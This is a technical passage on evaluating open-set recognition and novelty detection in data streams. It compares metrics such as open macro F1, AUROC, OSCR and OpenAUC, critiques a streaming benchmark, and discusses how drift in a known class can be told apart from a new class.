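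Overall accuracy can also overrate a model that rejects too much. A model that rejects everything has an accuracy of $q$, which is 90% in a garden where nine insects in ten are unknown. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) warns of this inflation and uses an F-measure instead.

The best threshold also depends on the share of unknown samples. Suppose that with a new threshold the detector catches 95% of unknown samples but rejects 20% of known ones, and that every accepted known sample is labeled correctly. At an unknown share of 10%, overall accuracy is 93.5% with the original threshold and 81.5% with the new one. At a share of 80%, it is 83% with the original and 92% with the new one. *OpenAUC* (2022) notes that the share is not available during training. In a stream, it may also change from one week to the next.

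### Accuracy on each side, and open macro F1

Known-class accuracy is the fraction of known-class samples that the model labels correctly. Unknown-class accuracy is the fraction of unknown samples that it rejects. Neither depends on $q$ if the model and the mix of classes within each group stay fixed. Reporting only one of them can mislead, because a model that rejects every sample has perfect unknown-class accuracy but zero known-class accuracy.

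Open macro F1 combines errors of both kinds in one number. For each known class $i$, $TP_i$ counts its samples that get label $i$, $FP_i$ counts other samples that get label $i$, and $FN_i$ counts its samples that get any other output, including "unknown". Then

$$P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{TP_i}{TP_i+FP_i}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{TP_i}{TP_i+FN_i}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

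The sums include only known classes, so correctly rejecting an unknown sample does not raise the score. An unknown sample affects the score only when the model assigns it to a known class $i$, which increases $FP_i$.

Open F1 can overrate a model that never rejects samples as unknown. In *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, a closed-set forest labelled every known-class sample correctly and every unknown sample wrongly. Its overall accuracy was 35%, so about 65% of the test samples were unknown. Its open macro F1 was 59%, and its open micro F1, which pools the counts of all classes before dividing, was 52%. If only 5% of the test samples were unknown, the same behaviour would give an open micro F1 of 97%.

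Two models can also have the same open macro F1 but treat unknown classes in opposite ways. Suppose the test contains 100 samples of each of the two mosquito species and 20 bees. Model 1 labels 90 of each species correctly, labels the remaining ten as the other species, and rejects every bee. Model 2 also labels 90 of each species correctly, but it rejects the remaining ten and labels ten bees as one species and ten as the other. In both models, each species has 90 true positives, ten false positives and ten false negatives, so $F$ is 0.9.

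*OpenAUC* turns this into a general objection, stating that if a model makes enough false positives on known classes, another model exists that has the same F-score but accepts every unknown sample as known. The objection also applies to the paper's version of Youden's index, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus one, calculated over the known classes.

Palechor and colleagues criticise a different version of macro F1, in which "unknown" counts as one more class. This version treats accepting an unknown sample like confusing two known classes, although the consequences may differ. Some papers also choose a separate threshold for each class, so the same sample can count as both known and unknown.

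Normalized accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on known and unknown samples, $\lambda A_K + (1-\lambda)A_U$. *OpenAUC* argues that one can't choose the weight $\lambda$ without knowing the share of unknown samples. It also claims that, under mild conditions, a model that correctly rejects no unknown samples can outscore one that correctly rejects many.

That second objection depends on the weight $\lambda$ and on the definition of $A_U$, which *OpenAUC* writes as the fraction of rejections that are correct. If $A_U$ is instead the fraction of unknown samples rejected, a model that rejects none of them scores at most $\lambda$. With equal weights that maximum is 0.5, so the model cannot beat one that scores 0.9 on both parts. With $\lambda = 0.95$ the objection holds, because a closed-set classifier with 95% known-class accuracy scores 0.903, while a model with 90% accuracy on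 known classes and 80% on unknown classes scores 0.895.

### Measures that do not need a threshold

Many open set models compute a score $r(x)$ that is higher for samples that look more unknown, and reject a sample if its score passes a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises how well the score separates the two groups. If there are no ties, it equals the probability that a random unknown sample scores higher than a random known one:

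$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(r(x_u) > r(x_k)\big).$$

AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation of known and unknown samples, whatever the share of unknown samples. But it does not measure which known label the model chooses, so a classifier that always swapped two known mosquito species could still have an AUROC of 1.

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which Palechor and colleagues prefer, includes the label. For a probability threshold $\theta$, it plots two rates against each other:

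$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known samples with the correct label and probability above } \theta}{\text{all known samples}},$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown samples with any known-class probability above } \theta}{\text{all unknown samples}}.$$

CCR is the correct classification rate and FPR is the false positive rate. With a threshold of zero, the model accepts everything, so CCR equals its closed-set accuracy and FPR is 1. Raising the threshold lowers both. A designer willing to accept 5% of the unknown insects can read off what share of mosquitoes the trap will still label correctly.

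A curve is hard to fit in a results table, so researchers often report a single "OSCR" number. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, found that many papers do not specify how they computed this number, so their results can't be compared. Bisgin and colleagues assume it is the area under the curve.

OpenAUC is such an area with an exact definition. Draw one known sample, with true label $y_k$, and one unknown sample. The pair counts as a success only if the classifier $h$ labels the known sample correctly and the unknown sample has the higher score:

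$$\text{OpenAUC} = P\big(h(x_k) = y_k \ \text{ and } \ r(x_u) > r(x_k)\big).$$

OpenAUC cannot be calculated from closed-set accuracy and AUROC alone. If both are 0.9, OpenAUC can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if all the ranking failures involve known samples that the classifier also mislabels, and 0.8 if they all involve known samples that it labels correctly.

A good area under any of these curves shows that the scores rank samples well, but not that the system has a good threshold, which a trap needs because it has to open or close its door as each insect arrives. In a stream, the model also changes as it learns, so pooling scores from the whole stream compares known samples scored by an early model with unknown samples scored by a later one. If the scale of the scores has shifted in between, the area can be low even though each version of the model perfectly separated the samples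 it scored. Computing the area within each chunk avoids this if the chunk contains enough unknown samples.

### Balanced accuracy and four scores built on it

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, or of the accuracies on known and unknown samples. For the detector above, it is $(0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875$ at every unknown-sample share. *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* (2019) uses it as the main measure because it allows a fair comparison between balanced and imbalanced datasets. Its drawback is that it stays at 0.875 even when unknown samples are so rare that the detector's precision falls to 14%.

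Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so it also hides which of the two is weak. In Komorniczak's 2026 comparison of novelty detectors on drifting streams, the method with the best balanced accuracy ranked only third on recall and third on specificity. Other methods were better on one and much worse on the other. Someone who minds one kind of error far more than the other might reasonably choose one of those methods.

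Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz proposed four scores, all based on balanced accuracy, which separate the parts of the task. As Komorniczak describes them:

- The outer score covers only the choice between known and unknown.
- The inner score covers ordinary closed-set classification. If the model rejected a known-class sample, the score uses its most probable known label instead.
- The halfpoint score also covers known-class samples, but a rejection counts as an error.
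- The overall score treats "unknown" as one more class, with the same weight as each known class.

The two mosquito models have identical F-measures but differ on these scores. The table is based on the assumption that Model 2's most probable label was correct for each mosquito it rejected.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes labelled correctly | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Mosquitoes rejected | 0 | 20 |
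| Bees rejected | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Open macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Outer score | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Inner score | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Halfpoint score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Overall score | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The overall score depends on the number of known classes, though not on the sample share. A perfect closed-set classifier scores 1 on each of $k$ known classes and 0 on "unknown", so its overall score is $k/(k+1)$. With two known classes that is 0.67, and with 20 it is 0.95. In Komorniczak's streams, where the model goes from two known classes to five, such a classifier's score would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 without it rejecting a single sample.

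### Error rates from work on novelty detection

Researchers who study concept evolution in streams have their own measures. Gaudreault (2026), in *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams*, gives the usual definitions for a stream of $N$ samples, of which $N_c$ belong to new classes:

$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{FN}{N_c}, \qquad F_{\text{new}} = \frac{FP}{N - N_c}, \qquad \text{Err} = \frac{FP + FN + FE}{N}.$$

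In these formulas, $FN$ counts new-class samples that get a known label, $FP$ counts known-class samples that the model labels as new, and $FE$ counts known-class samples that get the wrong known label. Papers usually give $M_{\text{new}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ as percentages. The detector above has an $M_{\text{new}}$ of 20% and an $F_{\text{new}}$ of 5%. If it never confuses one known class with another, its total error is 5.15% when 1% of samples are new and 12.5% when half are.

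All three measures treat the new classes as one, so they record no error when a model gives two new classes, such as bees and wasps, the same new label. They also count a buffered sample as correct if it belongs to a new class, even if the model never learns that class.

In *Evaluation of Multiclass Novelty Detection Algorithms for Data Streams*, De Faria, Goncalves and colleagues (2015) developed an evaluation method for streams with several new classes. As Gaudreault describes it, the evaluator labels each group the model discovers with the most common true class among its members. The combined error (CER) is then half the sum of each class's false positive and false negative rates, weighted by class size. Samples still marked "unknown" count toward a separate rate.

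With the matching step alone, a model that puts every new insect in its own group makes no errors between new classes, because each group contains only one class. De Faria and colleagues therefore added a second measure that penalises the number of groups.

### The framework of Gaudreault and Branco

Gaudreault and Branco (2025), in *Prioritizing the Essential*, proposed replacing most of these measures. For separating new from known classes, they use a weighted harmonic mean of $1 - M_{\text{new}}$ and $1 - F_{\text{new}}$. They write its weight as β, which has nothing to do with the unknown-class ratio, so $w$ stands for it here:

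$$M_w = (1+w^2)\,\frac{(1-M_{\text{new}})(1-F_{\text{new}})}{w^2(1-M_{\text{new}}) + (1-F_{\text{new}})}.$$

With $w = 1$, the example detector scores 0.87. A closed-set classifier scores 0, whereas binary balanced accuracy would give it 0.5.

For streams with several new classes, they use adjusted mutual information (AMI). It compares two ways of dividing the samples into groups, $U$ by true class and $V$ by the model's output:

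$$\text{AMI}(U,V) = \frac{MI - E[MI]}{\text{mean}(H(U),H(V)) - E[MI]}.$$

$MI$ measures how much information the model's grouping gives about the true classes, $E[MI]$ is the amount expected by chance, and $H$ is the entropy of a grouping. AMI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. It does not require matching groups to classes, and splitting a class into many tiny groups lowers it. In Gaudreault's experiments, results with an AMI near 0 had 1 − CER values from about 0.4 to a perfect 1.0. However, AMI does not depend on the names of the groups, so a model that consistently swapped the two mosquito species would get the same score as one that labeled them correctly.

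The framework also measures speed. Time to detection is the number of samples of a new class that arrive before the model first assigns one to a new group. Time to classification is a running average of how many of a class's samples the model marks "unknown" before it gives a sample a different label. On one dataset, the ECSMiner algorithm needed 2,989 samples to detect the new class when initially trained on 20% of the known-class samples, and 13,898 when trained on 80%. A class that the model never detects has no detection time, so an average over detected classes can look better when the model misses the hardest ones.

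Finally, Gaudreault and Branco ask researchers to report four properties of the test stream:

- the time between the arrivals of new classes;
- the fraction of known-class samples used for initial training;
- the fraction of classes known at the start, and which classes they are;
- the concept sparsity, which describes whether samples of a class arrive in blocks or scattered among the others.

To test whether these properties matter, Gaudreault ran four algorithms on 24 datasets in more than 1,300 experiments, changing one property at a time. Raising the fraction of known classes from 20% to 60%, which lowers β from 0.8 to 0.4, increased the ECHO algorithm's average AMI by 0.205 but ECSMiner's by only 0.011. On two-class datasets, giving the algorithms 80% of the known-class samples in advance instead of 20% lowered ECSMiner's average $M_1$ by 0.232 and raised the MINAS algorithm's by 0.071.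 Studies that use different settings could therefore rank the same algorithms differently.

The experiments show less clearly why the scores change, because the properties vary together. The largest classes became known first, so a lower β also meant a smaller share of samples from unknown classes. Moving more known-class samples into the initial training set raised that share. For example, if half of a dataset belongs to unknown classes, moving 80% of the known-class samples instead of 20% raises the unknown classes' share of the remaining stream from 56% to 83%.

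Gaudreault also tuned each algorithm for the baseline setting only, which may have put the other settings at a disadvantage. The tuning used AMI on 5% of the dataset or 10,000 samples, whichever was larger, so it used nearly all of one dataset that has only 10,129 samples.

### What the protocol decides

The four properties don't include label delay, although the algorithms in those experiments differed widely in the labels they needed. ECSMiner requires the label of every sample after a delay, ECHO requests some labels, and MINAS uses none once the stream has started. Differences in their scores therefore partly reflect how many labels each one received.

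The timing of labels determines which samples count as unknown. If labels arrive immediately, only the first bee comes from an unknown class, but if they arrive ten chunks late, every bee in the first ten chunks does. Komorniczak's protocol releases the labels of a new class when the next new class appears. Other protocols could release them after a fixed number of chunks or only once the model has detected the class. The last rule is closer to practice, but it gives each model a different training set, because a model that fails to detect the bees never receives their labels.

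Once labels for an unknown class arrive, that class also starts to count as known in the scoring. In Komorniczak's experiment, the inner and halfpoint scores dropped when the second new class appeared, because they now included the first new class, which the model had only just begun to learn. The drop therefore does not mean that the model had become worse at classifying the original two classes.

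Barcina-Blanco and colleagues merged the unknown classes in training, whereas *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* merges them only for scoring, so the merging does not affect what the model learns. Even then, frequent classes can dominate the score. If bees and wasps are both unknown classes, and a trap rejects all of 1,000 bees but none of ten wasps, its unknown-class accuracy is 99%, but the average over the two species is 50%.

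The order of the samples also affects the score. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues interleaved known and unknown samples at random, so their test does not include a sudden arrival of unknown samples. Gaudreault arranged one stream in long blocks, starting with only new-class samples. ECHO's $M_1$ fell to zero when the first known-class samples arrived, after about a thousand samples. A single average over the stream can hide such a failure. In Komorniczak's 2026 comparison, plots over time showed that nearly all methods got worse between chunks 126 and 154, when the most common unknown class was particularly hard to recognise.

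Barcina-Blanco and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest Youden index, using the same true and false positive rates from which they calculated AUROC. This requires knowing which test samples are unknown, so the accuracies at that threshold are better than one could expect from a deployed system. Palechor and colleagues make the same criticism of papers that report the maximum F1 on the test set.

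Komorniczak instead set thresholds at $\theta = \mu - \epsilon\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the classifier's confidence on training samples, and plotted the results for six values of $\epsilon$. Some settings reached outer scores of up to 80%, but a user would still have to pick $\epsilon$ before seeing the unknown classes.

*Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) uses ten of the 20 categories in a Baltic Sea dataset as known classes and keeps the unknown classes for validation separate from those for the final test. Researchers can then set the threshold using some unknown classes without using the ones that produce the reported result. The threshold may still work poorly on other unknown classes. Bisgin and colleagues found that most methods rejected classes well if training included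 examples of them as negatives, but tended to do poorly on unknown classes that were absent from training.

### A minimum set of figures

Most of the threshold-based measures above are simple functions of a confusion matrix, so the most useful thing a study can publish is the matrix for each chunk, with "unknown" as an output and every unknown class in a row of its own. Alongside it, readers need at least:

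- the numbers of known and unknown classes and the unknown-sample share, each over time;
- known-class accuracy, with rejections counted as errors, and unknown-class accuracy for each class separately;
- the precision of rejections, at the test's unknown-sample share and at the share expected in use;
- the OSCR curve or OpenAUC, if the model produces a score;
- the time to detection of each new class, and how many classes the model never detected;
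- the label delay, the fraction of samples whose labels the model received, and the data used to choose the threshold;
- the same results for a closed-set classifier and for a model that rejects everything.

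## How do incremental classifiers perform as more of the classes are unknown?

Barcina-Blanco and colleagues built a benchmark in which they ran three systems on the same datasets while raising β, the unknown-class ratio. A classifier that never updates detected no unknown samples at any β. One that keeps learning detected almost none when few classes were unknown and more when many were, but it tended to lose accuracy on the known classes as it detected more. The researchers' own system, which adds clustering to the classifier, detected the most unknown samples overall but also rejected many known ones.

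The incremental classifier's improvement owes a lot to the protocol, which gives it more labelled examples of "unknown" as β rises.

### The data and the three systems

The benchmark has one real dataset and 40 synthetic ones, which come in two families. In isoGauss, each class is a round Gaussian cluster. The hyperCube datasets draw on a generator that Isabelle Guyon designed for a 2003 competition on variable selection, which places clusters around the corners of a hypercube. The researchers tested both families at β values of 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75, and the real dataset, the insect signals of Souza and colleagues, at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7.

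All three systems use a softmax classifier. The static system trains it once, on labelled samples of the known classes, and never updates it. The incremental system keeps updating it during the stream. The third system, sOSR (for "streaming open set recognition"), combines an incremental classifier with a streaming version of k-means, an algorithm that represents a dataset by $K$ cluster centres, or centroids. Here $K$ is the number of known classes.

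The researchers used models from River, a Python library for learning from streams, with their default settings. They wanted to compare kinds of system rather than find the best score each could reach, so the results are weak evidence of how well any of the models would perform after tuning.

### How sOSR decides what to reject

The system begins with a warm-up period on known classes, in which it trains the classifier and places the centroids. When a new sample $x$ arrives, sOSR measures its distance $d_j$ to each centroid and turns the distances into weights that add up to one:

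$$w_j = \frac{1/d_j^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/d_i^2}.$$

It then computes the normalised entropy of the weights:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j \log w_j.$$

$H$ is 0 if one centroid has all the weight, which happens when the sample lies exactly on it. It is 1 if the sample is equally far from every centroid. If $H$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma_H$, sOSR outputs "unknown". Otherwise the classifier assigns a known label and the sample updates the clusters. The classifier learns from the true label when it arrives. The benchmark did not use the framework's module for turning groups of rejected samples into new classes.

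The rule can detect unknown samples that a softmax threshold misses. In the earlier example with class A at 1, class B at −1 and an unknown class C at 10, the softmax classifier assigned C to A with a probability close to 1. With centroids at the two class centres, C is 9 units from one and 11 from the other, so the weights are about 0.60 and 0.40 and the entropy is 0.97. An unknown sample between the classes, at 0.2, also has a high entropy of 0.89. Very distant samples always have high entropy because their distances to all the centroids are nearly equal, so sOSR's known region is bounded as long as the threshold is below 1.

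But that edge can be far from the data. Suppose two classes each have a standard deviation of 1, with centroids at 0 and 100. The table gives the entropy at several positions.

| Position of the sample | Distance to the nearer centroid | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| −100 | 100 | 0.72 |
| −20 | 20 | 0.18 |
| −3 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

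A sample at −20 is 20 standard deviations from the nearest class, so it almost certainly belongs to neither class. But it is six times closer to the centroid at 0 than to the one at 100, which gives the first centroid 36 times the weight of the second and an entropy of only 0.18. With a threshold of 0.2, sOSR would accept every sample from about −22 to 15 as a member of the first class.

The rule compares the distances with each other but not with the spread of the class. A threshold of 0.01 would fix this example, since it accepts only samples within about three standard deviations of a centroid. If the second centroid moves to 10 and the spreads stay at 1, the classes are still well separated, but the same threshold accepts only samples within 0.3 of a centroid and rejects about three-quarters of each class's members. No single threshold suits every class in a stream where some classes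 are close together and others are far apart.

Entropy also depends on the number of centroids. A sample 1 unit from its own centroid and 10 units from every other has an entropy of 0.08 with two centroids and 0.20 with ten. In the benchmark, a higher β means fewer known classes and therefore fewer centroids, so the same $\gamma_H$ becomes more permissive for such a sample as β rises.

Having many features causes another problem. If each of 33 independent features has a standard deviation of 1, a typical member of a class is about 5.7 units from its own centroid, because small deviations add up across features. If a second centroid is 6 units from the first, the same sample is about 8.3 units from it. The sample's entropy is then 0.91, even though a line between the two centroids would separate the classes almost perfectly. Unknown samples equally far from both centroids have an entropy of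 1, so the threshold has to fall in the narrow range between these values. The insect signals also have 33 features, but many of these are probably correlated, which would weaken the effect.

### Results on the synthetic data

The table shows results averaged over the hyperCube datasets. F1 is open macro F1, which counts true positives only for known classes. The unknown-sample share is calculated as if all classes were the same size.

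| β | Unknown-sample share | Incremental: unknown-class accuracy | Static: F1 | Incremental: F1 | sOSR: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 43% | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Even with three-quarters of the classes unknown (β = 0.75), the incremental classifier recognised only 16% of unknown samples on average. Accuracy also varied widely between tests. At β = 0.4, the standard deviation was 0.11, almost four times the mean of 0.03. An accuracy of 0.5 in one test out of twenty and 0 in the rest would produce about these figures. At β = 0.6 and 0.75, the standard deviations were 0.19 and 0.17. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues attribute the variation to the unpredictable position of the unknown classes in the feature space.

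The incremental and static classifiers have the same F1 to two decimal places at every β. The incremental classifier recognises some unknown samples, but it also labels some known-class samples "unknown", which seems to cancel the gain.

Both scores also rise slightly with β, even though a higher β adds samples that the static classifier cannot label correctly. A higher β also leaves fewer known classes to confuse with one another, and on hyperCube this seems to have outweighed the extra false positives. F1 alone therefore does not show that the static classifier is mislabelling a growing share of the stream.

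sOSR has the lowest F1 throughout. The researchers explain this by the sample share: most arriving samples belong to known classes, so wrongly rejecting them costs more than catching unknown ones gains. If that were the whole explanation, the gap should narrow as unknown samples become more common. On hyperCube it hardly changes, at 0.18 for β = 0.1 and 0.18 again for β = 0.75. Their other explanation, a threshold that sends many known samples to "unknown", fits these averages better.

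The differences between sOSR and the other two systems in known-class and unknown-class accuracy were statistically significant under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance out. The differences in F1 were not always significant at higher β. The significant difference in unknown-class accuracy between sOSR and the static classifier means little, because the static classifier always scores zero and even a system that rejected samples at random would beat it.

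### Why more unknown classes help the incremental classifier

The incremental classifier learns "unknown" from labelled examples, as it would any other class, and the number of those examples depends on β. With classes of equal size, the benchmark's sampling rates of 20% for known classes and 10% for unknown ones give an unknown-sample share of

$$q = \frac{0.1\beta}{0.2(1-\beta) + 0.1\beta} = \frac{\beta}{2-\beta}.$$

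Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 1,000 samples each. At β = 0.1, the stream contains 200 samples of each of the nine known classes and 100 samples labelled "unknown". At β = 0.6, it contains 200 samples of each of the four known classes and 600 labelled "unknown". The "unknown" class is therefore the rarest in the first stream and the most common in the second.

This would raise the score even if the classifier learned no faster. Suppose it misses the first 50 unknown samples and then recognises all the rest. Its unknown-class accuracy is 50% in the first stream and 92% in the second, because test-then-train averages the same 50 mistakes over more samples. To separate the effect of β from that of the sample share, an experiment would have to keep the number of unknown samples fixed while changing the number of classes they come from.

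Merging the unknown classes also makes them harder to learn. The logits in softmax regression are linear, so the region assigned to each class is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, if a known class is at 0 and two unknown classes are at −5 and 5, a classifier that labels both −5 and 5 as "unknown" must also label 0 as "unknown". With a separate label for each class, it could label all three correctly.

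Real datasets have more features and so more ways to draw a boundary, but a higher β puts more scattered clusters under the same label. This may partly explain why unknown-class accuracy on hyperCube stayed so low. It would also fit Barcina-Blanco and colleagues' observation that the classifier may make room for unknown samples at the expense of the known classes.

sOSR's entropy rule, unlike the incremental classifier, needs no labelled examples of unknown classes to reject a sample. The comparison between the two systems therefore mixes a supervised task with a mostly unsupervised one.

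### Results on the insect data

AUROC is the probability that a random unknown sample has higher entropy than a random known one, so it measures how well sOSR's score separates the two without depending on a threshold. On the insect data it was 0.57 at β = 0.1, 0.55 at 0.25, 0.64 at 0.5 and 0.52 at 0.7, with no steady trend. The standard deviations were between 0.02 and 0.05, so the result at β = 0.7 is within one standard deviation of chance (0.5). Even at β = 0.5, where AUROC was highest, the known insect had higher entropy than the unknown one in more than a third of random pairs.

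At β = 0.25, sOSR rejected 54% of unknown samples and labelled 41% of known ones correctly, with an F1 of 0.36. For comparison, rejecting 54% of all samples at random would catch the same share of unknown insects. If an ordinary classifier then labelled the remaining samples and was 70% accurate on the known ones, 32% of all known samples would be labelled correctly, so sOSR does somewhat better. An accuracy of 70% is plausible for these signals, since the best stream classifier tested by Souza and colleagues, an adaptive random forest, reached around 70% on their 24-class data. The classifier would need to be 89% accurate on known insects for random rejection to match sOSR.

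The average of sOSR's two accuracies is 0.475. A model that rejected every insect would average 0.5, but it could not identify any mosquitoes.

These results could also be worse in practice, because Barcina-Blanco and colleagues used the true labels to choose the threshold with the highest Youden index (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate). In a test with 100 unknown and 1,000 known samples, even an uninformative score has a best Youden index of about 0.06 on average, because some threshold does well by luck.

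The paper also attributes some of the poor results to "the fixed value" of $\gamma_H$. The two descriptions are compatible if the researchers chose the threshold once for each test and held it constant through the stream, or if one threshold controlled the cluster updates and another controlled the final scoring.

The Youden index doesn't account for how common unknown samples are, either. At β = 0.1, catching one unknown sample raises the index as much as wrongly rejecting about 18 known ones lowers it.

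The paper reports no AUROC for the static and incremental classifiers on the grounds that they cannot explicitly predict unknown classes. But AUROC requires only a score, not a decision. The score could be the largest softmax probability for the static classifier and the probability of the learned "unknown" label for the incremental classifier. Without an AUROC for the static classifier, the benchmark cannot show whether the clustering improves on a plain confidence threshold.

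### Cluster quality and detection

Barcina-Blanco and colleagues trace much of sOSR's trouble to its clusters, since the distances are only useful if the centroids represent the known classes. To test this, they computed the Davies–Bouldin index of the clustering:

$$DB = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j \neq i}\frac{s_i + s_j}{d_{ij}}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the average distance of cluster $i$'s members from its centroid, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between centroids $i$ and $j$. For each cluster, the index uses the neighbour from which it is least well separated. Low values mean compact clusters that are far apart. The researchers plotted the average AUROC for each kind of data and each β against this index and found that better clustering correlated with better detection.

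The plot is limited evidence for such a link, though the link is reasonable to expect. It has only 14 averages, from five values of β for each of two synthetic families and four for one real dataset, and the three kinds of data differ in many ways besides cluster quality. Compact, distant clusters also mean the classes are easy to tell apart, which would help almost any rejection method. A stronger test would keep the data fixed and vary only the clustering algorithm.

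Even with good clusters, the rule needs a measure of how far each class normally extends. In the example with centroids at 0 and 100, the Davies–Bouldin index is about 0.02, which is excellent, but a sample at −20 is still accepted as known at a threshold of 0.2. Better centroids would not help because they are already in the right places. The Extreme Value Machine is meant to estimate how far each class extends from its distances to other classes.

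The benchmark used streaming k-means, but *General information about River* lists five other clustering algorithms in the library, including DenStream and DBSTREAM. These two group samples by density, so they can follow clusters of irregular shape and do not need the number of clusters in advance. A class made up of several separate groups, such as one insect species recorded at different temperatures, could then have several clusters. It is unclear whether this would improve rejection, because the benchmark included neither algorithm and more clusters would also change the entropy.

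### A stream with little drift

The samples were interleaved at random, so every part of the stream has roughly the same mix of conditions and the known classes do not drift. A static classifier therefore loses little by not updating. The hyperCube results are consistent with this, as continued learning did not improve F1 at all.

The original insect streams, with their scheduled temperature changes, would have been a harder test. Souza and colleagues found that stream classifiers generally struggled more with incremental changes than with abrupt ones. In sOSR, a slow temperature change would move known insects away from their centroids, possibly beyond the threshold. Because only accepted samples update the clusters, the centroids could then stop following the class. They might keep up if the change were slow enough, but a shuffled stream can't be used to test which would happen.

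*Stream Clustering Robust to Concept Drift* (2025) observes that evaluations of new clustering methods often ignore drift as well. The paper introduces an algorithm, SDOstreamclust, and reports that it adapts well to drift on real and synthetic data. The algorithm is therefore a natural candidate to replace k-means in sOSR, but the study evaluates cluster quality and does not test rejection.

*Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) tests how methods learn new classes from unlabelled data in drifting streams. It reports that existing methods often deteriorated badly in streams with several drifts, while its own method, SCIL, recovered when earlier conditions returned. One comparison method combined a multi-class classifier with the local outlier factor, which flags samples in sparser regions than their neighbours. It scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on the three synthetic datasets, but between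 0.38 and 0.70 on the six real ones. This gap is a reason for caution about a benchmark in which 40 of 41 datasets are synthetic.

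## Why is drift in a known class hard to tell from a new class?

In the benchmark of Barcina-Blanco and colleagues, the known classes did not drift, so a rejection threshold that suited the start of a stream also suited the end. Drift can make a threshold outdated. For example, a model might give each sample a novelty score and reject samples with high scores. If the scores of known samples follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), a threshold of 1.64 rejects the top 5%. If drift then raises their mean score to 1, the same threshold rejects 26% of known samples, and at a mean of 2 it rejects 64%.

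### Recalibrate, adapt or freeze

A designer who notices the extra rejections can move the threshold, retrain the model, or leave both alone. The right choice depends on why the rejections increased. The table adds an unknown class whose scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Situation | Threshold | Known samples rejected | Unknown samples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any drift | 1.64 | 5% | 91% |
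| Known scores drift to a mean of 1, threshold stays | 1.64 | 26% | 91% |
| Same drift, threshold reset on known samples | 2.64 | 5% | 64% |
| No drift, new class at 20% of the stream, threshold reset on all recent samples | 3.68 | 0.01% | 25% |

After a known class drifts, resetting the threshold brings the rejection rate for known samples back to 5%, but the system then accepts more than a third of unknown samples because the known scores have moved closer to the unknown ones. Resetting the threshold this way also requires recent samples that someone has confirmed as known. Without labels, a system can only use the whole stream, for example by always rejecting the highest-scoring 5% of recent samples. It then rejects at most 5% of the stream, so if a new class makes up 20%, the system accepts at least three-quarters of that class.

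Retraining changes the scores, and how they change depends on which samples the model learns from. If it learns only from accepted samples, as the clusters in sOSR do, it misses the drifted samples that would correct it most. In the example, the accepted known samples average 0.56 after the drift instead of 1, so the first update covers little more than half the drift. If the model learns from every sample, a new class that makes up 20% of them moves the average from 0 to 0.6 although no known class has drifted, and the model begins to treat the new class as part of the known one.

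A frozen model avoids this contamination. It keeps detecting 91% of the unknown class as long as that class doesn't move, but its false rejections increase with each further drift. Komorniczak's 2026 detector, OWADD, runs two copies of a network, one that retrains after each alarm and one that stays fixed until someone confirms a new class.

The rejection rate is not enough to determine which remedy is right. A drift of one standard deviation raises it from 5% to 26%, and so does a new class that makes up 24% of the stream. The full distribution of scores is more informative here, because the drift shifts all the known scores while a new class adds a second group. But the two cases differ in this way only because this drift moved every known sample by the same amount.

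### Two histories that produce the same data

Without labels, all that a system can learn from a stream is the distribution of the inputs. This is a mixture with one term for each class:

$$p_t(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, p_t(x|y=j) + \pi_U\, p_t(x|U).$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the current share of known class $j$, $p_t(x|y=j)$ is the distribution of its inputs, and $\pi_U$ and $p_t(x|U)$ are the same quantities for an unknown class.

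Return to the trap that measures only wing-beat frequency. At first, species A at 350 to 450 Hz and species B at 550 to 650 Hz are equally common. Some weeks later, half of the signals lie between 350 and 450 Hz, a quarter between 550 and 650 Hz, and a quarter between 750 and 850 Hz. Writing $u_{400}$, $u_{600}$ and $u_{800}$ for an even spread over each range, the trap has recorded

$$p_t(x) = \tfrac12 u_{400} + \tfrac14 u_{600} + \tfrac14 u_{800}.$$

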